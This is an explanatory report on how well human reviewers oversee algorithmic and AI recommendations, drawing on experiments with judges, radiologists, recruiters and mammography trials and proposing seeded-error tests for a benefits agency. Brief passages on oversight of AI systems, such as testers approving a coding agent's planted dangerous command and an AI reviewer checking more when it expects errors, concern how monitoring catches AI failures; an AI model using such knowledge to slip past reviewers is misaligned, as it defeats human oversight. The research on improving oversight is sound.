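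These tasks were hard, and the profiles gave participants little information. About 32% of the defendants in the second experiment broke the terms of their release. A participant who answered "30%" for every defendant would have got about 0.78, which is better than the average for participants who had the score. Trying to tell defendants apart therefore made participants' predictions worse on average. Participants also had no important information to add, because apart from race and gender, the profiles contained only what the model had already used.

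Participants could not tell how good the advice was, which is the more troubling result for oversight. Each saw a different set of cases, so the score performed better for some than for others, but in the first experiment their ratings of its accuracy had no significant relation to its actual performance. Those who were more confident in their own predictions did worse. Most participants never learned the outcomes, so they had little basis for judging the score. But one group in the second experiment learned each outcome immediately after predicting it, and they could not judge the score's accuracy either.

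Green and Chen also tried presenting the score in other ways, such as explaining each prediction or asking people for their own estimate before revealing the score. Asking for an estimate first gave the best results, 0.782 for defendants and 0.813 for borrowers, but both were below the results of the score alone. People relied on the score more when it was more accurate in only one case, when borrowers' scores came with explanations. Explanations had the opposite effect with defendants.

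#### When a score changes what people care about

A score can also change how people weigh risk against other aims. A judge has to consider a defendant's liberty as well as the chance of a new offence, and a public lender may want to help poorer applicants even though some will default. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes a third experiment, with 2,140 lay participants. It examined how risky participants thought a person was separately from how readily they detained a defendant or refused an applicant at a given level of perceived risk.

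The score improved participants' risk estimates but also changed how they acted on them. When deciding on government loans for home improvements, participants who saw a score were more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3%. When deciding whether to detain defendants, those who saw a score responded more strongly to increases in perceived risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

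This can happen even when the score is correct. Suppose two caseworkers both think an applicant has a 30% chance of not qualifying. If the caseworker who saw that figure on her screen is more likely to refuse the application, the software has changed the agency's policy without anyone deciding to. Override rates and counts of corrected errors would not reveal this change.

The participants were laypeople rather than judges or loan officers, but professionals have shown related effects. Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one. The experiment could not show whether the judges weighed risk differently or changed their estimates of it.

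### Professionals given fair and discriminatory advice

Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a system that discriminates. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, set up the experiment in three steps:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for doing a job, and decided how much of some borrowed money to return, which stood for repaying a loan.
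2. The researchers trained AI models to predict how well applicants would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The "fair" models left both out.
3. That summer, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. About a third had no AI advice, a third had advice from a fair model and a third from a generic one. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen performed.

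The researchers told professionals who used the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These professionals were still as likely to follow the model's advice as those who used the fair model. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a Commission summary, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

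The professionals followed neither model closely. Even when a model clearly graded one applicant above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In an earlier account, EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the overseers largely ignored the advice. Most would have earned more by always following it, whichever model they had, and those with AI advice earned no more than those without.

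Yet this weak influence changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women over men with similar qualifications. With the fair model this preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce the existing bias by nationality.

These professionals departed from clear recommendations about 45% of the time, compared with 5% or less for Spanish police officers and Catalan prison staff. They still passed on part of the system's discrimination, though a regulator who looked only at override rates would conclude that they were exercising independent judgement. If reviewers override for reasons unrelated to the system's bias, even frequent overrides leave some of that bias in the results.

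Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest why they did not resist more. They saw their role as representing their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override recommendations. A reviewer who thinks her job is to serve the company's interests may not see correcting a discriminatory recommendation as part of that job.

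### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose between strangers on the basis of a few facts. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave 227 professional radiologists a task much closer to their normal work, reading chest X-rays from real patients. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The 2019 model was trained on more than 220,000 X-rays but was never given clinical histories.

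Five experienced chest specialists had assessed every case, and their averaged opinion served as the right answer. The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists by that standard. Seeing the clinical history made the radiologists more accurate on average, but seeing the model's predictions did not.

They had not ignored the model. Their estimates moved towards its predictions, which helped when the model was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Its advice also helped radiologists who were unsure and harmed those who were already confident. Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern with a model of how people combine evidence. In simplified form:

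*log odds after advice = b × log strength of the AI's evidence + d × log odds from the radiologist's own information*

The odds are the chance that the patient has the condition divided by the chance that they do not. *b* is the weight the radiologist gives to the AI, and *d* is the weight she gives to her own information. A radiologist who combined the two correctly would set both weights at 1 and count only what the AI added to what she already knew. Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias as giving the AI too much weight compared with one's own information (*b* greater than *d*). The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own information, which the researchers call automation neglect.

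They also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction as separate evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same image. Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1, or 67%. The AI's prediction is based on the same shadow and, taken by itself, would double the odds. It adds no new information, so she should stay at 67%. If she gives it full weight, she goes to 4 to 1, or 80%. If she gives it half weight (*b* = 0.5), she reaches about 74%.

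Suppose instead that the AI has found evidence she missed. She should go to 80%, but at half weight she again stops at 74%. The same habit makes her rely on the AI too much in the first case and too little in this one. Telling her to trust it more would improve this estimate but make the first one worse.

According to Agarwal and colleagues' analysis, a radiologist whose only mistake was giving the AI too little weight would still benefit from seeing its advice, though less than she could. But if she counts the same evidence twice, good advice can make her diagnosis worse.

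Given these mistakes, the researchers calculate that hospitals should leave most cases either to a radiologist without the AI or to the AI alone, and give few to a radiologist with the AI's advice. This is awkward for laws that expect a person to review a system's output. But the calculation assumes that radiologists will keep making these mistakes. The researchers find that if radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would suit a radiologist with the AI's advice. The radiologists were not hostile to the AI, since only 16% thought it inaccurate.

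### Distrust after seeing a mistake

People may also stop using a good algorithm because they have seen it fail, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 2015 experiments by Dietvorst and others, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts lost confidence in it, and many then preferred a human forecaster, even a less accurate one. They judged the algorithm's errors more harshly than a person's. Agarwal and colleagues liken these findings to their own.

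Green and Chen's second experiment shows one way this can happen. In the group that learned each outcome, 42.9% of participants matched the score on their first prediction about a defendant. Over the next 39 predictions, an average of 26.4% did. Many moved their predictions towards 0% or 100%, apparently because every outcome they saw was a yes or no. Their accuracy fell to 0.751, about the same as that of people who had no score.

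A prediction of 30% can look wrong whatever happens. Suppose three in ten similar defendants will break the terms. Someone who predicts 0% for all of them is exactly right seven times in ten and may feel she has outperformed the score. But her average accuracy is 0.70, while someone who predicts 30% each time gets 0.79. Similarly, a caseworker could lose faith in a system if she hears only about the recommendations that applicants successfully appealed and not about the correct ones.

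The Joint Research Centre's team also describes its professionals as averse to algorithms. But the professionals received no feedback on the AI's performance, and complained about that, so they cannot have been reacting to mistakes they had seen. They may instead have preferred their own judgement. An agency that shows caseworkers a fair record of the system's results might help those who overreact to a few errors, but would do less for those who never intended to use the score.

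### Advice that fits a prejudice

A reviewer may also accept advice that agrees with her prejudices and reject the rest, which researchers call selective adherence. A caseworker who distrusts foreign applicants, for example, might sign their refusals quickly and look for reasons to override recommendations to pay them. Her average trust in the system could still look reasonable, because her deference on refusals would offset her scepticism about payments.

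Green and Chen found this pattern in how lay people responded to Black and white defendants. Their first experiment measured the score's influence on a scale from 0 (people ignored it) to 1 (they adopted it completely). When the score was higher than people's own estimates would have been, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. When the score was lower, its influence hardly differed by race. In the second experiment, among people who saw the score in its simplest form, the gap for higher scores was much wider, at 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white ones.

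Participants also departed from the score differently for Black and white defendants. In the first experiment, they predicted a higher risk than the score in 30% of cases with Black defendants and 22% of those with white defendants. They predicted a lower risk in 29% and 37% of cases, respectively.

Race did not explain these departures once the researchers accounted for the defendants' other characteristics. Participants tended to go above the score for people with more previous arrests or convictions, and Black defendants had more of both on average. The score already included those facts, so participants were counting them twice, much as the radiologists did with the X-ray. A reviewer can therefore increase a disparity without consciously treating anyone differently by race. Race did, however, directly affect how far participants raised their estimates when the score was higher than their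 own.

Gaudeul and colleagues cite a study by Selten and others which found that front-line officials trust AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. This trust can be sensible and need not reflect prejudice, because two sources that agree are often more likely to be right, provided they are not prone to the same errors. To show prejudice, a researcher would have to change only the group of the person described in the file and see whether reviewers treated the same advice differently.

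The Joint Research Centre's experiment offers only weak support for selective adherence. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that professionals followed the generic model more often when its preferences matched their own. But that would happen even if they ignored the model, because two parties who both prefer men will often pick the same man. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about equally whether they had the fair model, the generic one or no AI.

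### Comparing the pair with the better of the two

Individual experiments cover only a few tasks, so *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compares the performance of a person and an AI system together with that of the better of the two alone.

That test is demanding. If the agency's caseworker makes 1,500 errors alone, the system makes 1,000 alone and the two together make 1,200, the system has helped the caseworker. But the pair fails the test because the system alone would have made 200 fewer errors. Comparing the pair with the system alone is also relevant for an overseer who is less accurate than the system, because it shows whether her changes removed more errors than they introduced.

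On average, combinations of people and AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. MIT Sloan (2024), Malone's business school, reports that the combinations often fell short in decision-making tasks but showed more promise in creative ones. It also reports that they did better where people working alone outperformed the AI. This may be because people who are good at a task are better at recognising when the AI is wrong. If so, human review will correct fewer errors as systems overtake their reviewers, unless the reviewers know things the systems do not.

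An average over such varied experiments does not predict how any particular agency will do. Many of the studies may also have given people a poor chance of succeeding. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined all 74 studies behind the meta-analysis and found that most left out features that help people learn, such as feedback on whether their decisions were right. Joint human–AI results were somewhat better in studies that gave this feedback. Explanations of the AI's advice were associated with better results when people also received feedback, and with worse results without it.

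This seems to conflict with Green and Chen's finding that feedback made people less accurate, but the difference in tasks may explain it. A person can learn from being told the right answer when an image either clearly shows a tumour or clearly does not, but a single defendant's behaviour is little evidence of whether a 30% prediction was good. The reanalysis compares studies that also differed in other ways, and its conclusions about feedback are tentative. A caseworker's task is somewhere between the two. An expert can tell her whether an applicant qualified, but only after spending half an hour on the file.

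### Evidence from newer systems

Most of these results come from experiments with scores and image classifiers that predate today's language models. A score of 59 gives the caseworker a number to accept or reject, while a language model can also write a persuasive paragraph about why the applicant should not be paid. If explanations without feedback tend to make joint decisions worse, fluent explanations could make wrong advice harder to resist. But the caseworker could also ask a language model which document it relied on and check that document, which she can't do with a score alone.

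In Anthropic's experiment on its coding agent, the clearest recent test with a planted error, most testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Green and Chen's participants could reasonably defer to a score that predicted better than they did, but Anthropic's testers had no such reason, because they could have caught the danger by reading the command.

Medical research suggests that people and language models can still improve each other's accuracy when neither reviews the other's answers. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined the answers of several people and several AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone, because people and models made different kinds of errors, which partly cancelled out. If a doctor changes her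 diagnosis after seeing the model's, the group loses some of the independence that made it accurate.

Recruiters have also improved on biased recommendations. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared the gender balance of candidate lists at different stages of recruitment, using a measure on which higher scores are fairer. The AI's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, while the lists recruiters chose from them scored 0.791. Lists from recruiters who searched by hand without using the recommendations scored 0.813. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for themselves.

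These recruiters did what the Joint Research Centre's professionals did not, perhaps because their tasks differed. The professionals had to choose between two people presented by the researchers, while the recruiters could look for candidates the system had left out. But recruiters could also skip the recommendations, so those who used them may have been filling different kinds of jobs from those who did not. A fairer list also does not show that the recruiters found the best candidates.

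### From the laboratory to the office

Many participants in these experiments had little at stake. Green and Chen paid people $2 plus a bonus of up to $2, and their answers did not affect real defendants. A judge has more at stake, but she may also have many other cases to decide that week. Green and Chen argue that lay people are still a useful guide, because judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases, some of them more strongly. The mistakes Agarwal and colleagues found among radiologists partly support this argument. However, the Dane County trial, which took place in a real court, found that a risk score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

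Laboratory experiments also restrict what participants can find out. Green and Chen's participants could not question the defendant, and the Joint Research Centre's professionals could not interview an applicant. Their results therefore provide little evidence about reviewers who, like the Allegheny hotline workers, learn things that are not in the system's data. But even the radiologists, who were more accurate when they had patients' clinical histories, did not combine that information well with the AI's output.

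Experimenters also decide which answers count as right. Tasks with clear answers let them measure automation bias, but the results are less informative about decisions with no agreed answer, such as the hiring choices that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss.

Researchers who plant errors in experiments often include far more than a working system would produce, because they need enough wrong recommendations to measure. This can make reviewers look better than they are. In a test where half the recommendations are wrong, the caseworker who overrides 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones would have an override precision of 92%, compared with 57% at the agency.

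She may not keep the same skill, either. In a test where every second recommendation is wrong, she soon learns to check each one. At the agency she might approve 30 correct recommendations in a row before she sees a wrong one, and by then she may have stopped checking them.

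## How human review can be tested and improved

In a seeded-error test, the agency takes files with known right answers, attaches wrong recommendations to some of them and mixes them all into the caseworker's work. It can plant errors about as often as the system makes them, so that the test doesn't overstate how well she catches them. The system gets one recommendation in ten wrong, so the agency prepares 2,000 test files, 200 with a planted error and 1,800 with a correct recommendation.

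### What the test measures

Suppose the caseworker overrides 120 of the 200 planted errors. Her catch rate is 60%, with a margin of about 7 percentage points either way, because another 200 errors would probably have given a slightly different result. The margin comes from the standard formula for a proportion:

*margin = 1.96 × √(catch rate × (1 − catch rate) ÷ number of planted errors)*

Her true rate is therefore probably between 53% and 67%. With only 50 planted errors, the margin would have been about 14 points.

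The files with correct recommendations show how often the reviewer wrongly overrides one. If she does so in 90 of 1,800 files, her false-override rate is 5%. In 10,000 real cases, she would correct 600 wrong recommendations and override 450 correct ones, for a net correction of 150.

A small error in estimating the false-override rate changes this result a lot, because correct recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. With 1,800 correct files, the agency can estimate that her net correction is probably between about 40 and 260, but with only 200 it could not tell whether she removed or added errors on balance.

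The override rate alone would not reveal any of this. Suppose a colleague takes the same test:

| | Caseworker | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| **Planted errors overridden** | 120 of 200 (60%) | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| **Correct recommendations overridden** | 90 of 1,800 (5%) | 180 of 1,800 (10%) |
| **Override rate** | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| **Wrong decisions left in 10,000 real cases** | 850 | 1,750 |

The two have the same override rate, but the agency would be better off with no reviewer at all than with the colleague.

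Preparing the test takes a lot of expert time. An expert who needs half an hour to confirm each correct file would spend 900 hours on them, although the agency could use the same files to test every caseworker. A quicker method is to recheck 200 of the overrides a caseworker makes in her real work, which takes 100 hours. This estimates her override precision but provides no information about the errors she approved.

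### Which errors to plant

Planted errors can be easier to spot than the system's own. To detect this, Ghanem proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the system's real errors by their miss rate on independently planted errors. The caseworker misses 40% of planted errors. If an expert rechecks a sample of her ordinary files and finds that she missed 60% of the real errors, the ratio is 1.5, which means the test understated her miss rate. The agency can reduce the gap by basing planted errors on ones that audits and appeals have already uncovered.

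The planted errors should also be ones nobody would dispute, such as a record that lists one child instead of four. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), a study of AI systems that make clinical decisions, ten annotators each judged the same 50 decisions. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. If experts disagree that much about a decision, an agency cannot fairly mark a caseworker wrong for how they judged it.

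PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a test in which Biro and others asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors, which included both false statements and omissions. According to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025), 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. With only four faulty drafts and 20 doctors, the exact rates are uncertain, but the doctors' confidence was a poor guide to their performance.

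The doctors caught omissions about as often as false statements. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) contrasts this with language models that check clinical notes, which were particularly weak at noticing omissions. An agency that tests an AI checker alongside its caseworkers should therefore plant both kinds of error, because a test with only false statements may overrate the software.

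### When reviewers know about the test

People may check more carefully when they expect errors. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer, which is easier to control than a person. Some of the drafts contained one wrong figure. When the researchers told the reviewer that errors were more common, it looked up more figures. With one lookup it caught about a third of the planted errors, and with nine it caught them all. In the cases the researchers examined, it missed an error only when it hadn't looked up a line that exposed it. A caseworker may not behave the same way, but if she does, a test she recognises will show her checking more carefully than she usually does.

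The most concrete official proposal faces this difficulty. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends in a guide to Article 14 that providers build a "forced error" mode into high-risk systems. It deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether staff notice them. In one example, a system for awarding public aid proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs. The official must spot the problem, mark the proposal as wrong and enter the right range. Deployers would use the mode before launch and for training. The guide is not legally binding, and AESIA plans to revise it to reflect the 2026 changes to the Act.

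AESIA would allow the forced-error mode only in test environments, a sensible precaution because a planted error in a live system could become a real one. But an official who logs in to a test environment knows she is being tested. The agency could go further and put invented applicants into the ordinary queue, with a block that stops the software from sending them letters or money. If it keeps to a test environment, it should at least compare how long officials spend on each file there and in ordinary work. If a caseworker spends five minutes per file in the test but one minute in an ordinary week, the test doesn't measure what she catches at her usual pace.

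Staff should know that the agency plants errors, but not when. Knowing this may keep them alert. Ghanem cites research by Parasuraman and Manzey in which experts became less vigilant when automation was reliably right and recovered when its reliability varied. If planted errors have this effect, the agency has to keep planting them, because the catch rate it measured may fall once it stops.

### Checklists and empirical tests

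The EU AI Act requires effective oversight without specifying how to test for it. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether an organisation complies. An auditor could use a checklist, with items such as whether someone has told the overseer about over-reliance, whether she has adequate training, and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set period and record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and correct wrong decisions.

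A checklist takes few resources to use, but an organisation can tick every box without reducing any risk. It is also hard to make a checklist exhaustive, because one could always add more items about the overseer's skills or working hours. Empirical testing produces direct evidence but needs people trained to run such studies. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test as software and staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear answer.

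For a benefits agency, that order seems wrong. The colleague who caught 15% of the planted errors might have a training certificate and a working stop button, so the checklist result would be clear but misleading. A checklist is more useful for ruling arrangements out. If caseworkers cannot open the applicant's documents, the agency doesn't need an experiment to learn that they will miss errors in them. Arrangements that pass the checklist should then get a seeded-error test.

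Europe's draft standard on human oversight may require something similar. The contents list that DIN published has separate clauses headed "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias", which suggests that the drafters do not think a warning about the bias is enough. The headings do not show who would have to run the test or what result would count as a pass.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the Act's high-risk duties apply in December 2027, contracts will determine whether a human fallback is real, if anything does. An agency buying a system now could therefore require the supplier to include a forced-error mode.

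### Finding out why reviewers miss errors

The manager cannot tell from a 60% catch rate what to change. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) offer a framework in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that helps with this decision. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describe three increasingly demanding ways to reduce them. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person corrects the system's errors and trusts it when it is right, ideally so that the two together do better than either alone.

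Gaube and colleagues also list what an overseer needs. The relevant information must be available, and she must notice it and interpret it correctly. She must then be able to intervene, and the intervention must be feasible in the time she has. The manager can sort the 80 planted errors that the caseworker missed in the same way:

| What went wrong | Missed errors | What might help |
|---|---|---|
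| The evidence was not on her screen | 30 | Access to documents and to the applicant |
| She did not open the document that contained it | 25 | More time, or a flag on the document |
| She read it but accepted the system's conclusion | 15 | Judging the case before seeing the recommendation |
| She spotted the error but did not override | 10 | More authority, or less work per override |

These numbers are invented, but an agency could get real ones from its software logs and a short interview about each missed error. With real numbers, the agency would avoid paying for training when the caseworker missed an error because they could not see the tax record. Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on four fields, including hiring and air traffic control, but they leave open how best to measure whether oversight works.

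#### Judging before seeing the advice

If the caseworker reads the recommendation first, she may look for reasons to agree with it. The agency can hide it until she has entered her own view. Ghanem cites an experiment by Buçinca and others in which "cognitive forcing" designs reduced over-reliance. These designs make people think before they accept advice, for example by having them reach a judgement before the machine's answer appears.

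Reducing over-reliance does not always improve decisions much. Green and Chen's lay participants did better when they gave their own estimate first, but they still did worse than the score alone. A person who trusts her first impression too much can reject good advice as well as bad.

The main drawback of having a caseworker decide before she sees the system's recommendation is the time it takes. She can check a recommendation in a minute, but she may need ten to reach her own decision. The agency could reserve this method for refusals or for a random tenth of files. The random sample would also let the agency measure how often she and the system disagree when neither has influenced the other.

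#### Required reasons

Asking for a written reason might make a caseworker look at the evidence, or she might just paste in the same sentence each time. There is less evidence for this than for having caseworkers judge the case first. The agency could ask for reasons in a random sample of both approvals and overrides, so that approving isn't the easier choice. It could also have the caseworker name the document she relied on, which a supervisor can check.

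The agency can test the effect itself by requiring reviewers to give reasons for a randomly chosen half of the files and planting 200 errors in each half. That is just about enough to distinguish a catch rate of 70% from one of 60%. A smaller improvement could easily be due to chance, so the agency would need to plant more errors before using such a result to justify several extra minutes on every file.

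#### A second independent reviewer

A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed, but the benefit depends on how the agency combines the two reviewers' decisions. Suppose two caseworkers each override 60% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One caseworker | 600 | 450 | 850 |
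| Two, and either can override | 840 | 878 | 1,038 |
| Two, and both must agree to override | 360 | 23 | 663 |

Letting either caseworker override the system alone catches the most errors but leaves more wrong decisions than having no reviewer. Requiring both to agree on an override leaves the fewest wrong decisions, although 640 of the system's original errors go uncorrected. The agency could also send disagreements to a third person, who would have about 1,335 cases to settle.

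Real reviewers are rarely this independent, especially when they read the same incomplete file or the second can see the first's decision. They may also rely on each other. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

A second reviewer also doubles the work. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to sustain this because they have too few experienced breast radiologists.

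#### Workload limits and real authority

Reviewers with too many cases may spread their attention too thinly to check any of them properly. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI was likely to grade incorrectly. The study collected opinions and did not measure how many errors each approach caught.

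A workload limit requires the agency to hire more staff, decide more slowly or review fewer cases. The agency can choose the limit by running the seeded-error test at several speeds. If the catch rate is 20% at one minute per file, 55% at five minutes and 60% at ten, five minutes is probably the best use of reviewers' time. Managers should also drop targets that undermine the limit. Gaube and colleagues warn against productivity targets that reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

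Authority requires more than an override button. Faas and colleagues use four requirements from Sterz and others: an overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when she should, control over her own conduct (which exhaustion can undermine, for example), and the motivation to do the job properly. The agency can test authority by following planted errors through to the final decision. If the caseworker proposes to correct 120 errors and her supervisor rejects 50 of the corrections, only 70 benefit applicants. More training for the caseworker will not fix this failure, which is the supervisor's.

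### Using a filter to direct attention

A filter can reduce the time these remedies take by showing reviewers which cases to focus on, as the agency's filter does when it flags 460 of the 10,000 cases. The strongest evidence for this kind of design comes from breast cancer screening.

In a Swedish trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each scan a risk score and highlighted suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

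The main results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The numbers of readings and of cancers found at screening come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The false-alarm rates come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

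| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| **Women screened** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| **Share of cancers caught at screening** | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| **False alarms** | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| **Cancers diagnosed between screenings** | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with 44% fewer readings and hardly any more false alarms. The 12% drop in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial showed that the AI-supported method was not substantially worse on this measure.

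This is better evidence than most of the laboratory experiments, because the trial followed real patients for two years. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the AI choosing which scans got a second reader and how much from it highlighting suspicious areas. The trial also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing health professionals with AI, since at least one radiologist read every scan.

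That last feature matters for the agency, whose filter lets unflagged recommendations take effect without review. To copy the Swedish design, the agency would have one caseworker review each of the 9,540 unflagged cases and two review each of the 460 flagged ones. If each review took one minute for an unflagged case and ten minutes for a flagged one, the total would be about 310 hours. The agency would first have to test whether a one-minute review catches anything.

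*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score exceeded a preset level, the scan went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than two radiologists alone. It gives people the final say and keeps the software from influencing their first judgement, but it still requires a second radiologist.

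Both designs depend on the threshold. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran at 12 sites without affecting care, the new data differed enough from the old to require a new threshold. An agency should likewise check a supplier's threshold on its own cases.

A filter also cannot make up for a weak reviewer. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews of payments in SNAP, the US food assistance programme, and counts how many jurisdictions would reach a target. When staff reviewed only flagged cases, the number fell from 21 to 17 if the AI flagged 60% of detectable errors instead of all of them. It fell by the same amount if the AI's performance stayed constant but staff corrected only 60% of the real errors it flagged. When staff also carried out ordinary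 reviews, which can find errors in unflagged cases, at least 24 jurisdictions reached the target in each of these scenarios. Because the error rates are assumptions, the simulation shows how the results depend on the AI and staff together, but does not predict what any state would achieve.

### Reviewing cases that the filter did not flag

If caseworkers see only flagged cases, the agency never learns what its filter misses. It may conclude that the filter is improving when it has improved only on errors that people were already catching. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a mammography system on Norwegian data. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with the older version. For cancers found between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%.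 Under the Swedish rule, only one radiologist would have read the scans for the other 55%. Ecancer cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted only 20–30% of such cancers on the earlier scan, so not all of the low scores were mistakes.

Cancers that screening misses are often discovered later, but a wrongful refusal may not be, so the agency has to look for missed errors by having an expert review a random sample of unflagged cases. A sample of 500 would contain about 38 errors and take about 250 hours to review, at half an hour per case. From that, the agency could estimate that between about 500 and 940 of the 9,540 unflagged recommendations were wrong. Software should choose the sample, because staff would tend to pick cases that look suspicious and so overestimate the error rate.

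Some unflagged cases should also go into the caseworker's ordinary queue, without a label. If she sees only flagged cases, most of which contain an error, she may start to treat the flag as proof and overturn the 180 correct recommendations among them. She needs to know why the filter flagged a case to check it efficiently, so the screen could show the reason after she enters her first judgement.

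The manager can also use the errors in the sample to decide which rules to add. If 12 of the 38 errors involve applicants who share a home with relatives, a new rule could refer such cases to a caseworker. The next sample should come from the cases that the new rule leaves unflagged.
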